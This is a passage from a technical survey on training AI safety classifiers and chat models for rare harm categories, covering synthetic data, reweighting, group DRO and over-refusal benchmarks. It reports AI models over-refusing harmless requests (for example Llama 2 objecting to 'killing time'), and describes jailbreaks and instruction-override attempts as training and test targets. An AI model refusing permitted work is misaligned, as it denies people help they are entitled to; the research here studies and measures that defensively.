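Training a chat model requires a good answer to each request, not just the label that a guard model needs. One way to write these answers is critique and revision, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI. A model answers the request, criticises its answer against a principle from a written constitution, and rewrites it. It can repeat this with other principles. The developer then trains on only the request and the final answer. A stronger model can write the critiques, as in the harassment experiments of Del Pinal and colleagues.

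Suppose a user asks how to see whom their wife is texting, and the model's first draft recommends spyware. After a critique based on a privacy principle, the model might refuse and lecture the user. A second principle, about the user's underlying need, could lead it to ask what is worrying them and suggest how to raise it with her. The first draft and the final answer also form a preference pair, if someone checks that the final answer is better.

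The harmless prompt in each pair also needs an answer. The TRIDENT sets have no harmless examples, which may be why the models that Li and colleagues trained on them refused so many harmless prompts, even though GPT-4o-mini was instructed to give considerate, constructive answers.

### Filtering and checking

A second model should label each request without seeing the intended label, and the developer can drop the requests where the two labels differ. Ant Group did this for *SingGuard-NSFA*, repeated it after translating the examples into other languages, and then had a larger model check everything. This left 935,405 example user requests.

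Such filters also remove useful data. Two models disagree most often near the boundary, where examples are most useful for training, so people should read some of the rejected requests. The filter in TRIDENT would delete examples of any harm that Llama Guard 3 doesn't detect.

Removing near-duplicates can break up the pairs, because their two halves are similar by design. Ant Group avoided this by deduplicating the harmful and harmless examples separately.

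Finally, people read a random sample from each category. If they find no wrong labels in 100 examples, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Reading also catches faults that nobody thought to filter for. While making *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a set of rewritten toxic texts in four European languages, researchers noticed that one generator occasionally inserted Chinese text.

### GRAID

In *GRAID*, Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) measured how much synthetic examples improve classifiers of harmful prompts. They merged the categories of two public datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard, into four classes: illegal activities, violence, insulting language and controversial topics. They took 600 real prompts from each class, then added synthetic ones in two stages.

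In the geometric stage, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to rebuild a prompt from its class name and a single vector $t$. This vector is the sum of the prompt's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. A sum doesn't record word order, so the model can't copy the prompt exactly and writes something similar instead. Training added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i w_i \lVert t - e_i \rVert, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert t - e_i \rVert)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert t - e_j \rVert)}$$

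Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token in the output, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 3, controls the strength of the penalty. Tokens near the target count most, so for three tokens at distances 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 1.42, below the average distance of 2. The penalty mainly pulls one or a few tokens towards the target and constrains the whole text only loosely. This stage added 600 prompts per class.

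The second stage used several models, or "agents", in a loop. Mixtral-8x7B wrote four variations on each prompt by changing its tone or length, or by adding mistakes or irrelevant details. Mixtral also acted as evaluator and gave each variation two scores from 0 to 100, one for whether the original label still applied and one for whether the change was real. A variation needed at least 90 on both, and a separate embedding model had to rate its similarity to the original below 0.85. If it failed, the generator received an explanation and tried again, for up to five rounds. About three variations per prompt passed, and the researchers added 1,200 per class.

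The table shows macro-F1 on the original datasets' test prompts. In the last column, the second stage's 1,200 prompts are a random sample of Mixtral's output before the checks.

| Classifier and dataset | 600 real | With 600 geometric | With 1,200 more | With 1,200 unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
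| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The two stages together raised macro-F1 by 9 to 12 points, and the first stage produced more than half of the gain in every case. Without the checks, the second stage added nothing for RoBERTa and made ModernBERT worse on BeaverTails. Results for single classes varied much more. RoBERTa's score for illegal activities on WildGuard rose from 0.39 to 0.81, while ModernBERT's score for controversial topics on the same dataset fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

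Each of these classes had 600 real prompts, so none was rare. Kazemi Rad and colleagues suggest that a company could start from a small set of hand-written examples, such as attempts to extract its confidential information, but they didn't test this. They also didn't compare the synthetic prompts with the same number of additional real prompts, or with repeats of the originals.

Work on hate speech is closer to the problem of rare categories. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula (2024) added about 30,000 synthetic examples to 1,000 real posts to make up for groups that the data rarely mentioned. F1 rose by more than 10% for some kinds of hate, including hate based on religion, origin and disability.

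### Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety

Developers may also use synthetic data because real examples are legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA guard model that reads text and images in 12 languages. The team generated data for these harms as well as scarce ones, mostly as refusals and jailbreaks. Their eight-stage pipeline runs from collecting seeds to labelling.

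The paper doesn't show how much the synthetic examples helped. On two tests with images, the finished model's average F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the Gemma model NVIDIA started from. But the training mix also included human-labelled images, existing text datasets and harmless documents, and synthetic examples come last in a list ordered roughly by volume. Nobody trained a version without the synthetic examples, so the other data could account for the whole improvement.

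Synthetic material didn't always save time. In one arrangement, annotators received a generated prompt with a caption and had to find a real image that matched. They worked 25% to 30% more slowly than annotators who received a real image and wrote the prompt themselves.

### When the generator refuses or repeats itself

Models with safety training often won't write harmful requests. *The Parrot Dilemma* (2023) could not get Llama 2 to generate any offensive text. Kazemi Rad and colleagues chose Mixtral because Llama 3 had been less effective at writing malicious prompts. *UniGuard* (2026) used an uncensored model, as Wu and colleagues had.

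A developer can detect the problem by counting the usable examples per 100 attempts for each topic within the category. The category may have enough examples in total but none on the most severe topics. Liu and colleagues filtered out refusals by keyword, but that method won't catch a softened request. For example, a generator that should write a stalker's request may instead write a question about whether stalking is illegal.

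Even when a generator complies, its examples can lack variety. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) found that models trained to remove insults from text did worse when their training data was synthetic than when it was written by humans. The human data contained 390 different insults, whereas one generator used a single swear word more than 15,000 times.

Vocabulary growth is a simple test. The number of distinct words $V$ in a text of $n$ words roughly follows Heaps' law:

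$$V = K n^{\beta}$$

Ten times as much text contains four times as many distinct words if $\beta$ is 0.6, but only 2.5 times as many if $\beta$ is 0.4. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that vocabulary grows much more slowly in synthetic text than in human text, whichever model wrote it. Adding a second generator may therefore help less than hoped. The pipeline in *PersonaHate* (2026) combines eight generators with 2,285 personas chosen from 457,000. Text with more distinct words can still repeat the same situations, so the developer should also count the distinct scenarios in a sample.

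### When a classifier learns the style

The synthetic answers in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* were also about three times as long as the human ones. If all the harmful examples are synthetic and all the harmless ones are real, a classifier can separate them by length or polish without learning anything about harm.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) encountered this problem at JPMorgan Chase, as they describe in *Fence*. They showed a judge model one real and one synthetic query, asked it which looked artificial and why, and used its explanation to improve the generator's instructions. All the synthetic queries were harmful and all the real ones were harmless. When they let the judge's instructions evolve too, the judge drifted towards picking out the harmful query instead of the artificial one, so they kept those instructions constant.

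The most direct test of synthetic examples is to train a classifier on them and test it on real ones. Lakara and colleagues did this with queries that people had labelled. Their classifier's macro-F1 for detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions was 0.92, compared with 0.86 when the generator wrote its data in a single pass. For detecting off-topic questions, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45. Their classifier's accuracy on this second task was 76%, slightly less than it would have got by calling every question on-topic, so making the data look real was evidently not enough to teach it which questions were off-topic.

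The harmful and harmless examples in the test both need to be realistic. The harmful posts in *Chinese Harm-Bench* are real, but the harmless examples come from a set of answers to instructions, so a classifier might recognise them by style alone.

Ant Group tested its largest guard model on its own synthetic requests and on requests adapted from five public datasets. F1 was only somewhat lower on the adapted requests (91.3%, down from 97.0%), but the published precision and recall imply that the share of harmless requests the model flagged rose from about 4% to about a third. The harmless requests in the second test came from collections of attacks, so they may have been unusually hard to classify.

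Another test removes the harm from a prompt but keeps its style. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared malicious prompts with versions cleaned in this way. The two sets clustered together in the models' internal activations, and classifiers trained on those activations had learned surface patterns.

Synthetic text that stays close to real text can pass this kind of check. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used uncensored models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the internet forum 4chan. An automatic moderation tool still labelled 184 of the rewrites harmful, and tests found no significant difference between those 184 and their originals. Examples written from a definition alone could differ more from real text.

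### When labels drift and errors pass on

The other 16 posts, or 8%, had lost their harmful label. Small edits can also change the correct label. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) checked 500 altered sentences from each dataset by hand. Replacing words had changed the correct label in 4% to 6% of cases, while translating a sentence into another language and back had changed it in 0.3% to 1.5%. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) warns that labels can also become inconsistent when developers swap one identity group for another. To measure how often labels change, people should label a sample without seeing the intended labels, and the sample should include many cases near the boundary.

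A model trained on synthetic examples can pick up the generator's mistakes, but it doesn't pick up all of them. In *Chinese Harm-Bench*, GPT-4o scored only 0.60 at recognising fraud, even with the rules, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.75 after training on GPT-4o's posts. Writing a fraudulent post on request is apparently easier than recognising one. But if the generator misunderstands what counts as fraud, every post it writes will carry the same mistake.

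A developer can look for such mistakes by generating the data again with another model, training a second classifier on it, and having people review the real cases where the two classifiers disagree. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, most scores fell by only one or two points. The small drop is reassuring, but both models could make the same mistakes. A test labelled by models can also share errors with the training data. Seven models voted on the labels for Ant Group's tests, and two of them had also labelled the training data.

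### Material that may not lawfully be generated

Even with a good pipeline, the law limits what a developer can generate, and those limits go beyond images of child sexual abuse. Canada's Criminal Code covers some written material about the sexual abuse of children, and Britain's Terrorism Act makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information useful to terrorists. Britain's proposed exception for authorised testers concerns testing, so it may not cover making training data.

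The child-protection organisation Thorn published safety principles in 2024 that several large AI companies have adopted. Under these principles, developers should test models for child sexual abuse content only as far as the law allows. They should also keep images of children apart from adult sexual content in training data, because an image generator can combine the two.

A developer can still write refusal examples that contain no harmful content. The request names the harm in a few plain words, and the answer declines and says where to get help. In a preference pair, the rejected answer could be a promise to comply with nothing after it, or a cold refusal to someone who needed support. Benign requests on related topics are usually lawful and easier to write. They include messages from a parent who has found worrying messages on a child's phone, or from an adult who was abused as a child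 and wants to talk about it.

Examples from related categories can also help. This may be why the models that Kumar and colleagues trained did well on the child sexual abuse category after training on very few examples of it.

For images, a developer can write neutral text descriptions of what the model must reject, but these are a weak substitute. In experiments by Zong and colleagues, training on text carried over poorly to images. Child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation supply digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which let a company block those images without holding copies. Fingerprints can't identify newly generated images, so a guard model still has to recognise these without having trained on anything like them.

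## Upsampling, reweighting and mixing ratios

After collecting, selecting and writing all the examples it can, a developer may still have only 100 preference pairs for a rare category and 9,900 for a common one. In ordinary training, the rare pairs then make up 1% of the pairs the model trains on. The developer can give them more influence without new data by upsampling, which shows them more often, or by reweighting, which gives each one more weight in the loss. Both are easy to try, but choosing how much to upsample or reweight is harder.

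### Weights based on a category's size

Most rules start from $n_c$, the number of examples in category $c$. A common one draws each training example from category $c$ with probability

$$p_c = \frac{n_c^{\alpha}}{\sum_k n_k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, each category keeps its natural share, and with $\alpha = 0$, all categories get equal shares. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two categories here have weights of $\sqrt{9{,}900} \approx 99.5$ and $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the rare share rises from 1% to $10/109.5$, or about 9%. In 10,000 draws, each rare pair appears about nine times on average, while each common pair still appears 0.92 times instead of once.

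Researchers who train multilingual models face the same problem with rare languages and usually state the setting as a temperature, $\tau = 1/\alpha$. According to *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024), the mT5 model uses a temperature of 3.33. This is equivalent to an $\alpha$ of 0.3, which would give the rare pairs a 20% share.

Reweighting keeps the sampling unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Inverse-frequency weights are proportional to $1/n_c$, so a rare pair counts 99 times as much as a common one and the two categories have equal total influence. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) note in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* that inverse-frequency weighting usually works poorly on real data with a strong imbalance. Some researchers therefore weight by the inverse square root of the frequency, which has the same average effect as sampling with $\alpha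 = 0.5$.

Cui and colleagues propose a different correction, based on the idea that the 5,000th example of a category adds less than the 50th because it probably resembles one already there. They picture a category as a space with room for $N$ distinct examples. A new example either falls inside the part that earlier ones cover, with probability $E_{n-1}/N$, or adds one unit of coverage. The expected coverage, or "effective number" of examples, is then

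$$E_n = 1 + \frac{N-1}{N}E_{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

and each example gets a weight proportional to $1/E_n$. A $\beta$ of 0.999 means $N = 1{,}000$. The 100 rare pairs then have an effective number of 95 and the 9,900 common ones have 1,000, so a rare pair counts about 10.5 times as much.

The table compares the rules. For the weighting rules, the last two columns show how often each pair would appear if the developer sampled in proportion to the weights instead.

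| Rule | Weight of a rare pair relative to a common one | Rare share | Appearances per rare pair in 10,000 draws | Appearances per common pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural share ($\alpha = 1$) | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number, $\beta = 0.99$ | 1.6 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 9.9 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 0.92 |
| Effective number, $\beta = 0.999$ | 10.5 | 9.6% | 9.6 | 0.91 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 25 | 20% | 20 | 0.81 |
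| Effective number, $\beta = 0.9999$ | 63 | 39% | 39 | 0.62 |
| Inverse frequency ($\alpha = 0$) | 99 | 50% | 50 | 0.51 |

The effective-number rule's result depends heavily on $\beta$, even though the rule looks more principled than the others, and nobody knows how many distinct examples a harm category can contain. Cui and colleagues use one $\beta$ for every category because separate values are hard to find. In practice, $\beta$ therefore works much like $\alpha$, adjusting the weights between no reweighting and inverse frequency. They tested the rule on image classifiers, and near-duplicates are common in image data.

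All these rules depend on how the developer's list divides harms. If the 9,900 common pairs belong to 11 categories of 900 each, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the rare category a share of only 2.9%. Splitting a category into smaller ones also gives its examples more total weight.

Synthetic examples can also skew the formulas' weights. A category with 40 real requests and 3,000 repetitive synthetic ones would count as common and get little extra weight. A developer could count distinct scenarios instead of examples.

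### Training on the worst category

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) ignores size and gives more weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst. It looks for the parameters that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

In practice, training keeps a sampling probability $q_g$ for each group and updates it as it goes:

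$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta\,\ell_g)}{\sum_k q_k \exp(\eta\,\ell_k)}$$

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and two groups start at 50% each, with losses of 0.7 and 0.3. If the losses stayed the same, the higher-loss group's share would be 60% after ten steps and 88% after 50. As training lowers that group's loss, the shares even out again.

Group DRO suits a developer who doesn't know in advance which categories need help, since a category's rarity doesn't determine how hard it is to learn. But a category's loss can be high for other reasons. If its labels are wrong or contradict each other, the loss stays high and group DRO keeps giving the category more weight. Cui and colleagues warn of the same side effect in methods that give more weight to difficult examples. In SFT, a varied and warm answer to someone in distress is also harder to predict word for word than a stock refusal, so a self-harm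 category could have a higher loss than fraud even if the model handles both well.

Group DRO can also give a rare category too little weight. A large model can quickly fit 100 rare pairs, which brings their training loss close to zero. Group DRO then shifts weight to other categories, even though the model may still fail on new requests in the rare one. Measuring the loss on held-out examples avoids this, but leaves fewer rare examples for training.

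### Showing examples more often or counting them more

Upsampling a rare pair ten times and reweighting its loss by ten have the same effect on average, but they differ from one training step to the next. With a 1% share and 32 pairs per batch, 72% of batches contain no rare pair. Upsampling to a 9% share puts at least one in 95% of batches. Reweighting leaves the makeup of the batches unchanged, so the category has no influence on most steps and a very large influence on the rest. Many training programs also cap the size of each update, which reduces that influence.

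*Upsample or Upweight?* compares the two approaches for translation and multilingual language models. Upsampling rare languages at a high temperature made training converge faster than equivalent upweighting did, but also made the model more likely to overfit them. The paper therefore proposes starting training at a high temperature and lowering it later. A developer could do the same with harm categories by raising $\alpha$ towards 1 during training, though the paper's experiments cover only languages.

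A third option is to remove common examples until the categories are equal. Here that would discard 9,800 pairs, many of which may be improving performance on the rare category through transfer. Extreme upsampling also leaves out common examples, though fewer, if the number of training steps is fixed. With inverse-frequency sampling, about 60% of the common pairs would not appear in 10,000 random draws, compared with 37% at natural shares.

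### Why the weights can wear off

Even large weights may hardly affect the finished model. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the networks' predictions. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had mostly disappeared. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed, about the same as the 78% among models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

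This can happen when a network is large enough to fit every training example. The weights determine which examples a model gets wrong when it is too small to fit them all, but a large model doesn't have to get any wrong.

The loss function shows how the effect fades. Let $m$ be an example's margin, meaning how strongly the model favours the right answer. In DPO, $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$. For large $m$, the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

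$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 99 is therefore equivalent to subtracting $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ from the margin. That matters a lot when margins are around 5, but it is a difference of less than 1% if training continues until they are around 500. In simple linear networks, the boundary between the classes ends up depending only on where the examples lie, so neither reweighting nor upsampling can shift it.

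Later work supports the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a formal theory of why the weights lose influence. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the argument to methods that change the weights during training, including group DRO. They proved that large models trained this way end up close to models trained without reweighting. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), networks trained with different importance weights all labelled about half of the cat and dog test images as dogs after some 230 passes through the training data.

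Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, can preserve some of the effect of reweighting. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large weights in the network preserved some of it, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A category's weight is awkward to set in this case because its influence depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Zhai and colleagues showed that a penalty too small to reduce accuracy on the training data doesn't help.

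Safety training usually makes between one and ten passes over the data, so the weights may still matter when it ends. But upsampling repeats the rare pairs more often, which brings them closer to the point where the weights lose their effect. With $\alpha = 0.5$, three passes over 10,000 examples show each rare pair 27 times. In DPO, a pair's gradient shrinks as the model learns it, and a weight of 99 delays this. The weighted gradient stays at least as large as that of a new common pair until $\sigma(m)$ reaches 99.5%, and by then the model may have memorised the rare pair.

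Repetition also adds no new phrasing, users or situations. Upsampling can keep common categories from outweighing the rare examples in training, but it can't teach the model anything those examples leave out. When Peng and colleagues trained a guard model on repeats instead of new variants, about nine times as many attacks got through.

### Tests in language models

No published experiment appears to have upsampled one harm category in a large language model's training data and measured the effect on that category. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the balance of the data in other ways.

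Pham and colleagues used equal numbers of examples per harm category, which amounts to the $\alpha = 0$ rule. On 700 BeaverTails prompts, with harm scored from 0 to 4, their method again had a small advantage over random selection that faded with more safety examples. Its average score was 1.32, against 1.48 for random selection, with 150 safety examples, and both methods averaged 0.64 with 500. These averages cover all categories, so the rare ones may have gained more or less than the rest. The method also chose examples from a larger pool, so a rare category could gain new wording as well as a larger share. A developer already using all its examples would get only the larger share.

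Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested effective-number weights in DPO, though their task was labelling patients' messages to their doctors. A message can have several labels, and its weight came from the rarest one, which would also be a sensible rule for prompts that belong to several harm categories. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average F1 of 77.9 before DPO, 72.7 after unweighted DPO and 74.7 after weighted DPO, so the weights recovered only part of the loss. Another change, which kept DPO from making correct answers less probable, raised the score to 78.8.

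The rarest labels did not always gain the most in the finished system, which combined these changes. F1 rose from 31 to 59 for one label with 163 examples but fell from 78 to 73 for another with 162.

Removing harmful examples may help more than reweighting the data. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) weights each example in a fine-tuning set by how well it matches safe data. Weighting alone lowered a harmfulness score from 0.426 to 0.377, while removing the most harmful examples, without weighting, lowered it to 0.205.

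### Examples that later training erases

Rare examples may also need extra weight because the model forgets them sooner. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data, and repeatedly tested it on its original safety examples during this training. They called an example "vulnerable" if the model's answer to it ever turned from safe to harmful.

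Mostly the same examples were vulnerable regardless of the later task or how much harmful data it included. Chen and colleagues found that these examples were often under-represented in the safety data. They argue that the larger group dominates the updates, so the model learns the smaller one less thoroughly. These groups are not harm categories, though, so a vulnerable example could come from a common category.

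Their method, VAA, applies group DRO to the two groups. During training, it also shifts the model's weights slightly in the worst direction for each group, so the model learns to stay safe after such shifts. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 2,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with 10% harmful data. The table shows harmful response rates after this fine-tuning.

| Safety training | Harmful response rate |
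|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 32.9% |
| VAA, other examples only | 34.0% |
| VAA, vulnerable examples only | 29.3% |
| VAA, inverse-frequency sampling | 28.6% |
| VAA without groups | 26.4% |
| VAA with 10% of examples in the wrong group | 21.1% |
| VAA | 20.0% |

Fixed inverse-frequency sampling did no better than using no groups. The two differed by about two points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test prompts, but the adaptive version's lead is much too large to be chance. Across four fine-tuning tasks, VAA lowered the average rate from 34.5% to 24.8%. The groups found with Llama also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate fell from 33.1% to 22.1%.

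These results favour weights that adjust to the model's performance over weights based on example counts. They also mean that a rare category can look fine at release but be among the first to fail after a customer fine-tunes the model. Developers who allow fine-tuning should therefore retest rare categories after a trial fine-tuning run.

A developer without such a trial can reasonably start with $\alpha = 0.5$, because it gives the rare category a much larger share with little loss to the others. The developer should also train a second model with $\alpha = 1$ for the same number of steps, and compare the two models on harmful answers and over-refusal in the rare category.

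### Imbalance in preference data

Preference data can also be unbalanced because some groups of people supply more of it than others. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studied users who want different things but agree on what is unsafe. In simulated movement tasks, two groups both wanted to avoid forbidden areas, but one preferred low speed and the other high speed. The low-speed group supplied ten times as much data. The reward model trained on both groups' comparisons still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it scored low speed too highly.

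Their theory explains both results. If everyone ranks a safe outcome above an unsafe one, the reward model learns that ranking, whoever supplied most of the data. Where users disagree, the majority can decide everything. With $T$ possible outcomes, the learned ranking matches one group's ranking exactly if that group's share of the data exceeds

$$\frac{T-1}{N_{\min}+T}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of outcomes that the group ranks between any two whose order users dispute. With 100 outcomes and an $N_{\min}$ of 50, a 66% share is enough. If some disputed outcomes are next to each other in the group's ranking, the guarantee requires more than 99%.

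If harm categories behave like users, imbalance should do little damage where one rule fits both the rare category and the common ones, as with fraud and malware, and more where the rules conflict. If 99% of the pairs favour a short refusal and 1% favour a warm reply to someone in distress, a reward model that can't distinguish the situations will learn to prefer refusals. This is only an analogy, because a reward model can use the prompt to detect that it concerns self-harm. Lin and Brown's experiments also mostly used simulated robots, with one very simple language test.

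A developer can also change the balance of the answers within each category. Many preference pairs come from "best-of-$N$" sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the best one becomes the preferred answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, where the rejected answer is an independent draw, the learned gap between a better answer $y$ and a worse one $y'$ is roughly

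$$N \ln\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

where $F$ is the share of the model's answers that are no better than the given one. Suppose $N$ is 4, an acceptable answer is at the 60th percentile and a harmful one at the 20th. The gap is $4\ln 3 \approx 4.4$. If more of the answers fall between the two, so that the harmful one drops to the 10th percentile, the gap grows to $4 \ln 6 \approx 7.2$. Mediocre answers therefore make it easier to learn the difference between harmful and acceptable ones.

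The researchers tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF with 512 pairs per reward model. Upsampling low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while upsampling high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. This suggests that a developer with few prompts for a rare category should collect a range of flawed answers to each prompt instead of repeating pairs that contrast a perfect answer with a terrible one. The experiment measured only how well reward models rank answers, not whether a chat model trained with them becomes safer.

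Pukdee and colleagues also recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce. On a general preference dataset, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. But the smaller dataset may save less work than it appears to. They say that finding the best of $N$ answers takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A tournament of 16 answers has four rounds and 15 comparisons, so the smaller dataset would need about 31,000 comparisons and the larger one about 8,000. A large $N$ saves work only if an expert can pick out the best answer at a glance.

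### How much general data to add

Developers usually mix safety data with general data, such as ordinary questions and answers, so that the model stays useful. A category's share of the mix is its share of the safety data multiplied by the safety data's share of the mix. If safety data makes up a quarter of the mix, a category with 1% of the safety examples makes up 0.25% of the mix. Using $\alpha = 0.5$ within the safety data raises its share of the mix to about 2.3%.

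In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 4,000 safety demonstrations with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. More general data preserved more of the models' other abilities but weakened the safety gains. Among the general datasets, LIMA left the models safest but reduced their general ability the most, while OpenOrca did the reverse.

The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded, followed by accuracy on MMLU. The last row uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

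| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 70.4 | 18.3 / 54.5 | 56.7 / 56.8 |
| 4,000 safety | 0.1 / 67.2 | 0.1 / 9.3 | 0.0 / 6.3 |
| 4,000 safety, 12,000 general | 16.3 / 68.8 | 15.3 / 63.4 | 29.4 / 55.5 |
| 4,000 safety, LoRA | 7.8 / 69.5 | 0.5 / 53.5 | 7.2 / 53.4 |

Training all the weights on safety data alone stopped nearly every jailbreak but badly damaged two of the three models, which often refused harmless requests. Adding general data restored their knowledge but let many jailbreaks through again. Both mixes had the same number of safety examples, so the share of safety data seems to have mattered. Djuhera and colleagues found that the number of safety examples seemed to matter more than their share, but they tested with plain harmful requests. A small share may be enough to make a model refuse those requests but not enough to stop jailbreaks.

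LoRA largely avoided the trade-off without any general data, though neither test in the table measures over-refusal on benign neighbours.

Mou and colleagues also used LoRA to add safety data in stages, dividing 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and training on one group at a time. Llama's rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, with little loss of general ability. A developer who discovers a rare category late could try adding data for it the same way, without rebalancing the whole mix. But each stage added new types of jailbreak, not new kinds of harm, so the result may not carry over to a category the model has never learned.

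## Detecting and preventing overfitting to narrow examples

A model trained hard on 40 examples of a rare category might refuse every prompt that contains a certain word, refuse only in the first few words of an answer, memorise the training answers, or change its behaviour on subjects the examples never mention. An overall safety score can fail to reveal any of these problems.

### Refusing because of a word

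If every training prompt with the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model can reach a low training loss by refusing whenever the word appears. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) called this lexical overfitting and introduced the first widely used test for it. The test has 250 safe questions, such as how to kill weeds or build a weapon in Minecraft, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, so the test also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made by slightly editing the safe questions.

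The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked about killing time at an airport, it first objected and then listed some ways to do it. Training was not the only cause of the refusals, because removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that Meta supplied with the model, cut full refusals to 14%.

XSTest soon became too easy for the best models. To produce harder prompts in bulk, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used Mixtral to write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that still sounded alarming. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe, leaving 80,000. A hard subset contains the roughly 1,300 that several leading models refused.

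Some of those refusals may be correct. In a check against experts, the vote passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass are harmful, or up to about 1,400 of the 80,000, which is roughly the size of the hard subset. Models tend to refuse harmful prompts, so many of these could be in the hard subset, which is made up of refused prompts.

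*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench. One model wrote prompts that sounded harmful, another judged whether they were, and a prompt was kept only if at least one model from a pool refused it. Human annotators then picked 1,100 test prompts that a model could answer safely given enough context. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of them.

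Newer models do better, but they still differ widely. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave each prompt once to six models in August 2026 and counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was. The table shows refusal rates in percent.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
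| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest no longer distinguishes these models, but it is still useful for small, newly trained ones. The other two tests consist of prompts chosen because models refused them, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than these tests show.

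Training data doesn't cause every refusal. A separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times the share the model refused. A developer should find out which part of the system is refusing before writing new training examples.

Whether a model must over-refuse to be safe is less clear. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 open models between over-refusal and harmful answers. These measures differ because a model can respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing it. A general readiness to refuse raises both of the rates that Cui and colleagues compared.

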